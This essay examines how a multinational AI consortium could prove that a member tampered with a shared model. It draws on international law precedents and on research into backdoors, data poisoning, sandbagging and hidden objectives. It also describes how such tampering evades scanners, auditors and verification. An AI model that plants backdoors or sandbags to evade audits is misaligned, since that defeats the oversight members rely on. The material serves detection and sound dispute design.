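# Burden of proof and evidentiary standards for tampering allegations in a multinational AI consortium

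## What would a tampering allegation in a multinational AI consortium have to show?

A multinational AI consortium is a group of states that pool money, computing power, researchers and data to train an AI model that they share. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to that model, to its training data or training code, or to its test results. If one member accuses another of tampering, someone has to decide who must prove what, to whom, and how strong the proof must be. No consortium of rival states exists, and no court has tried such a case, so any answer has to borrow from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the World Trade Organization, nuclear safeguards and arms-control inspections, where states already accuse each other of breaking rules. The answer also depends on what engineers can learn by examining a model.

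Governments and analysts are considering joint AI development partly because access to American models now looks unreliable. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its Mythos model, then lifted the order on 1 July. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) lists pooling resources among the strategies that governments and analysts have proposed. Others include building national models, controlling a chokepoint in the supply chain, and adopting AI faster.

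### Who proposes a consortium, and how they treat sabotage

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues for a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with significant talent, data and computing capacity but not enough to keep up at the frontier alone. It puts the US share of global AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%, and projects that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members. Member states would oversee it, and an appointed leadership would run it day to day without waiting for consensus.

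The memo touches on sabotage in a note about renting computers. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to avoid foreign providers, who could inject vulnerabilities, manipulate the model's behaviour or cut off access. They add that better hardware security might one day make it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access to the machines. They don't discuss whether a member, or a member's employee, could do the same thing, or how members would settle a dispute. Yet with fewer facilities than members, some members must rely on machines in another member's territory, and the host state has the same physical access that Abecassis and colleagues worry about giving a foreign provider.

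Belfield (2024) gives more attention to insiders in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which appeared online in July 2025. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and the US national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. He takes seriously the worry that including allies makes theft or sabotage by adversaries easier, and his remedies include intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and a serious insider-threat programme. His cautionary example is Klaus Fuchs, the British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union inside the Manhattan Project. He calls a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

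In Belfield's account, the insider works for an enemy and the host needs protecting. He does not discuss what happens if an ally suspects the host. Washington would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who would keep what he calls "voice" and "exit", the ability to complain or leave. His account of the partnership includes no procedure for disputes.

*Access is Not Safety*, published by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey in August 2026, is the most recent of the three proposals. It builds on the Oxford memo, to which both contributed, so the two proposals are not independent. Members would share costs, access and key decisions. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add an emphasis on distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on the same training run, though they concede that nobody has shown that the newer techniques work at the scale of the largest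 models. They do not mention insiders, tampering or disputes between members. Distributed training would matter to all three proposals, because it would make several states hosts and spread the evidence across their jurisdictions.

The three proposals contain almost nothing on what a tampering allegation would have to show. They are pitches to prospective founders, so it is not surprising that they leave out disputes between founders. The treaties behind some older joint research projects do contain dispute clauses.

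### Five members and one accusation

Suppose five states, Members A to E, train one model together. Member B is the host member, meaning the training computers are on its territory and under its control. It also keeps the training record, which consists of the stored data, code, checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and access logs that an investigator could use to reconstruct the training run. All five members use the finished model to write software for public services.

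Some months later, engineers in Member A notice that when a request mentions A's electricity grid, the model often leaves a password check out of the code it writes. It rarely does so for any other grid. Member A announces that B's staff planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. Member B denies it.

A's announcement sounds like one claim. It contains four:

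1. Abnormality: the model behaves in a way that the members' agreed training should not have produced.
2. Intent: somebody caused this on purpose and without authority.
3. Identity: a particular person did it.
4. State responsibility: Member B is answerable for that person.

Security analysts often use the word "attribution" for both who did the tampering and whether a state is responsible for it. Using one word is convenient, but it hides the fact that proving the first does not prove the second. Most of the difficulty in a tampering case is in getting from one such finding to the next.

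#### Abnormal, but not deliberate

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only the description of the customer. It used 121 descriptions and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when no description was added, and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. The customer's location has no bearing on how to write secure code, so the rate should not have changed.

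A second AI model scored the answers. CrowdStrike checked its scores against a human's on 85 samples and found it 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. The scores are decent evidence of a difference in averages, but not about any single answer. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to establish a cause, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggested that training the model to respect Chinese political requirements had also taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected its code.

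Member A's discovery might have an equally ordinary explanation. The public code for A's grid may be old and full of flaws, and the model may have learned to imitate it. Or B's engineers may have deliberately changed the training data, but on instructions from the consortium's steering committee that A's delegate had forgotten, in which case the change would not be tampering.

An auditor might also find an unauthorised edit in the training data before anyone has seen the model misbehave. A clean test result would not refute that finding, since testers can miss a backdoor whose trigger they do not know.

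#### Deliberate, but by whom?

Suppose investigators search the training data and find 300 near-identical examples that somebody uploaded in one night. Each pairs a mention of A's grid with code that lacks the password check. An accident is no longer a serious explanation. This is data poisoning, which means planting examples so that a model learns something its builders did not intend.

That still does not establish who did it. Twelve engineers may share the account used to upload the files, three of them on secondment from Members C and D. An outsider may have stolen the password. Or the examples may already have been in a dataset that Member C contributed and B's staff merely loaded.

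Member A may not always need to identify the person who made the change. If only officials of B's computing agency could have made it, B could be responsible whichever of them did it. But A would then have to prove that nobody else had access, and B keeps the logs A would need to do so.

#### A known culprit, but not a responsible state

If an engineer employed by a private contractor at B's data centre confesses to tampering, she may have acted on orders from B's intelligence service, out of a grudge against A, or for money from a sixth state that would like the consortium to fail. International law generally holds a state responsible for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but not for everyone on its territory. Similarly, proof of what Fuchs did was not proof that Britain had spied on the Manhattan Project.

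Courts have faced this gap in a far graver setting. An international criminal tribunal convicted several individuals of genocide for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, but in 2007 the ICJ concluded, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, that it could not hold Serbia directly responsible for the same genocide. *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Lund University, uses the two outcomes to show how much can depend on the level of proof a court demands. The ICJ did find Serbia at fault for failing to prevent the genocide. Member A might similarly argue, as a fallback, that even if B did not order the sabotage, it failed to guard the computers. This lesser charge is easier to prove, provided that the consortium's founding agreement puts such a duty on the host.

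#### Why four likely claims can make an unlikely accusation

Splitting the accusation up also changes the arithmetic. Suppose the decision-maker thinks it 80% likely that the model is abnormal; 80% likely, if it is abnormal, that somebody did it on purpose; 80% likely, if so, that the named engineer is the culprit; and 80% likely, if she is, that B is answerable for her. The probability that all four claims hold is

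0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Each of the four steps is well over 50% likely, but the accusation as a whole is less than 50% likely because it requires all of them to be true. If the steps were equally likely, each would have to reach about 84% for the whole to pass 50%. Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem. Courts mostly avoid it by testing each element separately and never multiplying the probabilities, which is workable but makes it easier to find against the accused than the stated standard suggests. A consortium would benefit from deciding in advance which method it will use.

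Not every response requires all four claims, however. To withdraw the model from use, the members need to show only the abnormality. Dismissing the engineer requires proof of what she did, but not of whom she was working for. State responsibility has to be settled only if A wants B to pay compensation or lose its place as host.

### The vocabulary of proof

The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. If Member A carries the burden and the decision-maker cannot tell whether the 300 examples came from B's staff or from C's dataset, A loses, even if B looks suspicious.

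The burden of production, which is the duty to bring evidence forward at a given stage, is different and can shift between the parties. Member A might begin with its test results and a copy of the poisoned examples. If these amount to a prima facie case, meaning evidence that is enough for a finding if unanswered, B has to respond, perhaps with the access logs or an innocent explanation that fits the facts. B only has to put the matter back in doubt, not prove its innocence.

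If B says that the logs for that night are missing, the decision-maker may be able to use a presumption or an adverse inference. A presumption is a rule that treats one fact as established once someone has proved another, unless the opponent rebuts it. For instance, the founding agreement might provide that if logs vanish while in the host's custody, the decision-maker must assume that the host deleted them until it shows otherwise. An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld evidence it could have given. No rule compels that conclusion, so the decision-maker has to judge whether B could have produced the logs and what its failure to do so suggests. If the logs were lost in a disk failure that also destroyed records helpful to B, their absence is weak evidence against B.

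The last element is the standard of proof, which is how convinced the decision-maker must be before treating a fact as established. People often confuse it with the burden of proof, and Bills notes that some legal systems use that term for both the party that must prove something and the level of proof required. The ICJ separated the two in the Bosnian case, and separating them is useful here too, because a consortium could reasonably place the burden on A with a low standard, or on B with a high one.

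### The ladder of standards

Lawyers in the English-speaking world usually arrange the standards as a ladder:

- Reasonable suspicion: specific facts, more than a hunch, that make wrongdoing a real possibility. It can justify an inquiry but not a verdict. A's tests on the grid requests might reach it by themselves.
- Balance of probabilities, which Americans call preponderance of the evidence: the claim is more likely true than not. This is the ordinary standard in civil lawsuits.
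- Clear and convincing evidence: the claim is highly probable. American courts often require it for accusations such as fraud, where a finding does lasting damage to a reputation.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt: no sensible alternative explanation remains. Criminal courts require it for a conviction.

The balance of probabilities is the only standard with an obvious numerical threshold, which is anything above 50%. Commentators sometimes put clear and convincing evidence at around 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or more, but judges tend to avoid figures. On those figures, an 80% probability that B's engineer planted the examples would be enough in a civil suit but not in a criminal trial.

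The ladder is also not universal. According to Bills, the ICJ has no identifiable default standard and often does not state which one it is applying. When it describes the evidence it requires, its terms range from "sufficient" through "convincing" to "fully conclusive", and scholars disagree about whether these amount to three standards or five. She also warns that the Court's English can mislead readers with common-law training, because its procedure owes much to civil-law systems, where judges tend to speak of their own conviction rather than a stated threshold. Five member states could therefore sign an agreement that requires "convincing evidence" and mean different things by it.

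Fact-finding bodies, like courts, need a standard of proof. The Geneva Academy's *Standards of Proof in Fact Finding*, a research project that led to a 2014 report, looked at UN fact-finding missions, regional bodies and non-governmental organisations that assess alleged violations of human rights or humanitarian law. A consortium's forensic panel, a group of independent experts who examine the model and the training record and report their findings, would be more like one of those missions than like the ICJ.

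Failing to meet the standard of proof, whichever standard applies, does not show that an allegation is false. News reports in 2007 announced that the ICJ had "cleared" Serbia of genocide, but as Bills points out, the Court had found only that Bosnia's evidence did not meet its "fully conclusive" standard. If A's case against B fails in the same way, the accusation is unproven, but it may be true, and A may have made it in good faith. An accusation is abusive if A made it to gain an advantage, knowing it to be false or having no basis for it. Whoever brings that separate charge against A has to prove it.

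## What can forensic evidence about a model prove?

A forensic panel looking into Member A's accusation could examine the finished model and the training record. The model can show that something is abnormal, and sometimes the abnormality is so specific that an accident is hard to believe, but it contains almost no evidence of who was responsible. The training record is better evidence of intent, and its access logs can narrow down who made a change. Neither is likely to show whether an engineer was working for Member B's government, unless the logs contain the orders.

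### Searching the finished model

Member A already knows the trigger, so its engineers can give the model the same coding task thousands of times, changing only the name of the grid, and any member with a copy of the model can repeat the test. Consistently different results would be good evidence of abnormality. Usually nobody knows the trigger, and the panel has to look for a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is or whether it exists. Even in A's case, the other members would want to know whether the model contains a second backdoor aimed at them.

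Researchers measure how well searches for hidden behaviour work by training a behaviour into a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, a second AI model that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

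An automated tool has since done less well on an open replica of that model. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that gets a model to report what it has learned. The replica's answers to 100 general questions described 16 of its 52 unusual behaviours but never mentioned the objective behind them. A panel could use those 16 descriptions to show that the model was abnormal, but not what the changes were for.

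The teams in the Marks experiment examined a model that had something to find, so the result does not show how often auditors wrongly accuse a model that has nothing to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models of both kinds. Sandbagging means doing badly on a test in order to hide an ability. The UK AI Security Institute led the experiment, in which a red team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the question included a password. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team could give them odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, that did not lower their scores. A blue team of three or four people, who did not know how any of the models had been trained, then had 160 person-hours to work out which ones were sandbagging.

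The blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. To win outright, it had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagger and no more than 50% confident about any innocent model, which amounts to a standard of proof. It classified one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger, missing the other and flagging all three innocent models. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved the innocent models too, so an improvement did not prove guilt.

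These results are very poor, but they probably overstate the danger to an honest host. The red team chose the odd habits to cause false alarms, which nobody normally does to a model, though a member that wanted to frame B would have a motive to do so. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate an error rate.

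Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator so they could repeat the search many times. Each of their 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, plus extra training not to confess to it. One behaviour, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, is close to what a state might want from a shared model. The investigator identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58% using the best tool, in which another AI model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and outdated model, so a current one might do better.

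Even the 58% success rate rests on more lenient scoring than a court would allow. The investigator could submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right, but Member A could hardly bring ten accusations and win because one was correct. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. One tool, which adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often led models to admit to faults they did not have, so a panel should give little weight to a model's own confession.

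### Scanning for backdoors

Scanners designed specifically for backdoors have done better. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that works because models tend to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of that data and picks out recurring phrases. It then tries them as possible triggers, checking whether they change the model's internal activity and its answers. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, it found five of six.

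A successful scan of this kind is persuasive because it yields a phrase that members who distrust the panel can try on their own copies of the model.

However, the evidence on false alarms is weaker than it looks. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested mainly fixed phrases, on models with at most 14 billion parameters (the numeric weights that training adjusts). Member A's trigger is a subject, its electricity grid, which people can mention in many different ways.

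Some methods find phrases related to a backdoor's trigger but not the trigger itself. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases about deployment when the real trigger was a form of the word "deployment", but none of those phrases set off the backdoor. Such a result could help investigators decide where to look next, but they could not use it to demonstrate the backdoor to a sceptical judge.

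*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested several techniques on a range of backdoors. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor itself. Searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules and which also work on models nobody has tampered with. Knowing the attacker's aim should help. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters, gives the defender that knowledge, so it is closer to A's situation than a blind search is.

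### Why a clean scan cannot acquit

If the panel scans the model and finds nothing, that does not clear B, though B will want to say it does. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows why. In its example, a client pays a dishonest provider to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve the loan" and "refuse it". The classifier works as promised, but the provider keeps a secret key. With the key, the provider can slightly change any input to get whichever answer it wants.

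Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the doctored classifier from an honest one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier. For every such test,

P(test finds nothing | backdoored model) ≈ P(test finds nothing | clean model),

where the difference between the two sides is negligible. A clean result is then as likely from a guilty host as from an innocent one, so it shouldn't change the decision-maker's mind at all.

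"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a provider can hide a backdoor in a model, with the scope of the proof depending on what the investigator can see. If the investigator can only send inputs and read the answers, the provider can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. If the investigator has the complete model and the training data, the proof covers two simple kinds of model and assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In this second case, the provider runs the agreed program on the agreed data and interferes only with the random numbers that training uses.

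*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that later work extended the second result to a class of language models, under stronger cryptographic assumptions. The paper's own backdoors are undetectable even by a test with unlimited computing power. A scan may well still catch a tamperer who used a cruder method, as Microsoft's scanner usually did.

An attacker who can tamper only with training examples does not get the same cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned data, which mark the inputs that should set off the backdoor. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those labels, an investigator with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can learn it too, by repeating the attacker's training procedure.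 This could help a panel that had recovered Member A's 300 suspicious examples to work out which requests were dangerous. The method requires such examples, however, and Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

A clean scan is weaker evidence of innocence for a host than for an outsider, which makes it harder for an honest host to clear itself. An outsider who slips documents into a dataset controls only those documents, while Member B, as host, also controls the random numbers, the code and the finished file.

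Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a defender can weaken or even remove a backdoor without detecting it. The members could therefore try to repair the model while the case against B was still open, provided they kept an untouched copy as evidence.

### Why a working trigger does not prove intent

Suppose the panel's scan does find a phrase that reliably makes the model write insecure code. B can still argue that nobody planted it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes "natural" trojans, which clean models develop by learning false shortcuts from their data, such as always associating cows with grass. Attackers can potentially exploit these flaws just as they can planted ones, and the flaws often caused false alarms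 in the programme's detectors.

Ordinary differences in training can also look like tampering. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for triggers without running the suspect model, by comparing its weights with those of clean models built from the same base. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Without a correction for scale, however, it also flagged two of six clean models, because their training settings differed from those of the reference models. With the correction, it flagged none. If B's engineers had changed a setting without telling anyone, an uncorrected test might have made the change look like sabotage. Khilar does not claim that the method works on models with many more than a billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large models.

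The amount of bad data does not indicate intent either. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. They ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones had proportionally more training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase.

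The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), or 0.00016%. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later fine-tuning stage. A treaty should not adopt the figure of 250, because producing gibberish is much simpler than leaving a password check out of code for one country's grid, and a consortium's model would probably be far larger than those tested.

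If a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model, a tampering case may depend on an amount of data that could easily have been included by mistake. A web crawler might have collected the documents from one unusual site, or an engineer might have forgotten to delete the folder from a security exercise. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data inadvertently. The small number also weakens any inference from the scale of the operation to a government's involvement, since one junior employee can upload 250 files.

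The content of the files is better evidence. The 300 examples in Member A's case were too alike to be an accident. The panel could also retrain a copy of the model without them to see whether the backdoor disappeared. If it did, the panel would know that the examples caused it, but would still need the training record to find out how they got into the data.

### Committing to the record in advance

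B keeps the training record and could rewrite it after A complains. Hashed commitments would let the panel detect this. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. During training, B would send the other members the hashes of the dataset, the code and every checkpoint, without revealing the files. If a dispute arose, the panwould collect the files, compute the hashes again and compare them with the ones B sent. A mismatch would mean that the files were not the ones B had committed to.

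A match is less informative, because B can hash a poisoned dataset as easily as a clean one. The members also want to know that the committed data and code produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of this.

One of their methods has the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which a computer generates all the "random" choices in a training run. This matters because, in the undetectability theorem, control of the random numbers was enough to plant a backdoor. If B chose the seed alone, however, it could commit to a bad one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest, among other options, that several parties generate the random numbers jointly, which is safe as long as at least one of them is honest. In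 a consortium, each member could contribute to generating the numbers.

Another method relies on temporary overfitting, in which a model predicts data better just after training on it than it otherwise would. The panel could test a checkpoint from the right moment to see whether the model had trained on the 300 examples, even if B's data list did not include them. In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all known attacks on an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning.

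Proof-of-learning is still a good description of what a training record should contain. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains, the developer saves a series of checkpoints, a list of the data used to reach each one, and the internal state of the training algorithm. A verifier can then start from one checkpoint, rerun the training up to the next, and reject the record if the result differs too much from the saved one. Commercial developers may be reluctant to hand over their weights to a verifier. Consortium members already share the model, but some might object to showing their data.

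Rerunning every interval means repeating the whole of training, so a verifier would normally rerun only a sample. If there are 1,000 intervals and B altered one, a random sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including it. The odds are much better if the panel has a lead. In A's case, somebody uploaded the examples in a single night, so the panel can begin with the intervals that used them.

### Finding the step where two runs part

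Sometimes the panel will have two complete training runs to compare. Suppose Member A repeats Member B's training on its own computers, with the declared code, data and seed, and gets a different model. A says B departed from the agreed program, and B says A made a mistake. Refereed recomputation settles this dispute without requiring the referee to repeat a million training steps.

Both sides agree on the starting point but disagree about the end. The referee asks each side for a hash of its model at step 500,000, halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the runs diverged in the second half. If they differ, the runs diverged in the first half. The referee then repeats the test on that half and keeps halving the interval, so that the two sides always agree at its start and disagree at its end.

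If the runs diverged at step 620,001, for instance, the hashes match at step 500,000, differ at 750,000 and 625,000, and match at 562,500. After four rounds the dispute covers 62,500 steps, and after ten it covers fewer than 1,000. About 20 rounds isolate a single step, because 2^20 is just over a million. The referee then runs that step once from the last state both sides accept and checks whose result was correct. Neither side has to store a million copies of the model, because each can regenerate any state from the nearest checkpoint.

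*Verde* (2025) adapts this procedure to AI training and adds a second search inside the disputed step, which narrows the disagreement to a single operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. This leaves the referee very little to compute, but the parties still need somebody to carry out the second run. According to *Verde*, the whole process takes at least twice as much computation as the original program. Few members could afford to check the host's work in full at the cost the Oxford memo projects for a leading training run.

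#### Innocent mismatches between chips

The procedure also assumes that two computers doing the same calculation without tampering get exactly the same result, which often isn't true. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add them matters. For example, suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, and then does the same again, ending with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but different models of chip may split up long sums differently, and the small discrepancies can grow over a million steps. A hash comparison would then show a mismatch even though nobody had cheated.

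Making the arithmetic reproducible is cleaner than ignoring differences below some threshold. The panel would have to defend the threshold, and B might still make a small change without being detected. *Verde* includes a library of operations that give bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. The library covers the operations that the Llama family of language models needs, and even with its overhead, the whole procedure takes less than ten times the computation of a single run.

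The consortium would have to adopt reproducible operations before training starts. If B has already trained the model without them, a rerun on A's different chips may never match, so a mismatch would prove little. The panel might then have to repeat the disputed intervals on the type of chip B used, possibly in B's data centre.

#### What a mismatch shows

If the members have taken these precautions, a confirmed mismatch is about the best evidence of abnormality they could get, because it shows directly that the agreed training did not produce this model. What went wrong at the disputed step may also indicate whether the change was intentional. Scattered errors suggest a faulty memory chip, whereas 300 undeclared examples about A's grid suggest that a person added them. The access logs might then identify the account that loaded them, though in this case twelve engineers could use that account.

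### What a perfect match leaves open

If the rerun matches at every step, B has shown that the declared program ran on the declared data, but not that the data were clean. If the 300 examples had been in the declared dataset from the start, A's rerun would reproduce B's model exactly, including the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a similar limit in their own setting, where verified computation protects a client who is only renting computing power, but the problem is considerably harder when the provider also contributes expertise. A host member would probably contribute both, since its engineers would help choose the data and settings.

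The members could reduce the problem by having each contributor sign a hash of its data when handing it over. The panel could then tell whether the 300 examples arrived with Member C's dataset or appeared after B took custody. But even if they arrived with C's dataset, a stranger may have put them on a public website, and C's staff may have collected them without looking closely. Rerunning the training would not reveal who put them there.

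## How much suspicion should open an investigation?

The records that could explain Member A's discovery are on B's computers, so a forensic panel can do little without access to them. If A had to prove who was responsible before anyone examined those records, the investigation might never start, but if a bare accusation were enough, any member could send inspectors into a rival's data centre at will. Existing treaties differ on how much evidence an accuser needs and on who decides whether it has enough.

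### Inspections that go ahead unless blocked

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state that doubts another's compliance can start by asking it for an explanation, which it must give within 10 days. The accuser can also send its question through the Executive Council, a committee of member states. If the answers are inadequate, the Council can have a group of experts review the available information.

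The accuser doesn't have to try any of this first. It can request a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, provided it supplies the information that caused its concern. The head of the convention's secretariat checks that the request contains the required details, but nobody has to find it convincing. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

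This is a very low threshold, yet states have been reluctant to use it. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition launched air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead.

Governments often avoid even formally requesting an explanation, as Chalmers and Wingo (2024) describe in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, Britain questioned Russia through ordinary diplomatic channels. When states do use the formal procedure, a deadline can force a reply but can't ensure that it is useful. Forty-five states used the procedure over the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia called their suspicions "far-fetched"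 and sent back questions of its own, and by May 2024 the two sides had settled nothing.

### Inspections that wait for approval

*The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* requires more of an accuser. A request for an inspection must be based on data from the treaty's worldwide sensor network, on "national technical means", such as a state's own satellites and seismometers, or on both. An anonymous tip from an engineer at a test site would presumably not be enough by itself. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve the inspection within 96 hours.

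No state has been able to use these rules, because the treaty is not in force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it had not done so in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The CTBTO (2026), which would run the inspections, is formally still a preparatory commission.

The 30-vote rule was a compromise. *Article IV*, a US analysis of the treaty's verification rules, describes a long disagreement between states that wanted a "red-light" system, in which an inspection would proceed unless the Council voted against it, and states that wanted a "green-light" system, in which it would wait for a vote in favour. Some of the green-light states wanted to require a two-thirds majority. The two sides settled on a green-light system that requires 30 votes, or about 59%.

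Once an inspection is under way, the treaty uses both systems. Inspectors report within 25 days and then carry on unless a majority of the Council votes to stop them, but they can drill for radioactive samples only if a majority votes in favour. A consortium could likewise let routine work continue by default and require a vote for the most intrusive steps.

An approval rule could block every inspection. Chalmers and Wingo quote the US National Academy of Sciences conceding that the Council might demand so much evidence that it never calls one.

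### A test of evidence instead of a vote

Under the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, an authority in the importing country decides, without a vote, whether to investigate domestic producers' complaints of dumping. Dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. Article 5 requires the producers' application to include evidence of dumping, of injury to the industry, and of a causal link between the two. "Simple assertion" is not enough, but applicants need to provide only the information reasonably available to them. The authority must check that the evidence is accurate and adequate, and may open an investigation only if it finds "sufficient evidence" to justify one. It must drop the case promptly if the evidence turns out to be too weak, and must normally finish within a year.

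A WTO dispute over frozen fries clarified how much evidence is enough to open an investigation. Colombian potato growers had accused exporters in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands of dumping. The growers submitted the prices of exports to Britain instead of those countries' domestic prices, and said the two would be very close because Britain belonged to the same common market. The panel decided that Colombia had broken the agreement by opening a case without examining why domestic prices were missing.

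The arbitrators reversed that finding in the WTO's *Colombia* (2022) award. They rejected Colombia's argument that applicants could freely choose which prices to submit, but thought the panel had applied the test too strictly. They said that opening an investigation necessarily takes less and weaker evidence than imposing duties. The test was whether an unbiased and objective authority could have found the growers' evidence sufficient, which is easier to meet than a test of whether the panel itself would have found it sufficient.

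This approach would suit Member A. A's repeated tests on grid requests are indirect evidence, like the British prices, but they are what A can obtain without B's records. At this stage, A should have to show that the model is abnormal and explain how the records A wants could account for that, but it should not have to name a culprit.

The WTO's choice of decision-maker would not suit a consortium, however. The importing country's authority decides whether to investigate, so in effect the accuser's own government opens the case. Exporters accept this partly because the authority has no right to enter their premises. It can investigate abroad only if the firms agree and their government does not object. A consortium's inspectors would need to enter B's data centre, and B would never accept a rule that let A's own agency send them.

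Some inquiries can begin without an accuser. An anti-dumping authority can start one itself if it has the same evidence a complainant would need, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can seek a special inspection on its own judgement.

### Accusations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that allegations can go unresolved when nobody has the power to investigate. It has no inspectorate. Members promise to consult one another about problems and can take a suspected breach to the UN Security Council. Chalmers and Wingo count only two formal consultative meetings in the convention's history, and neither ended with an agreed finding.

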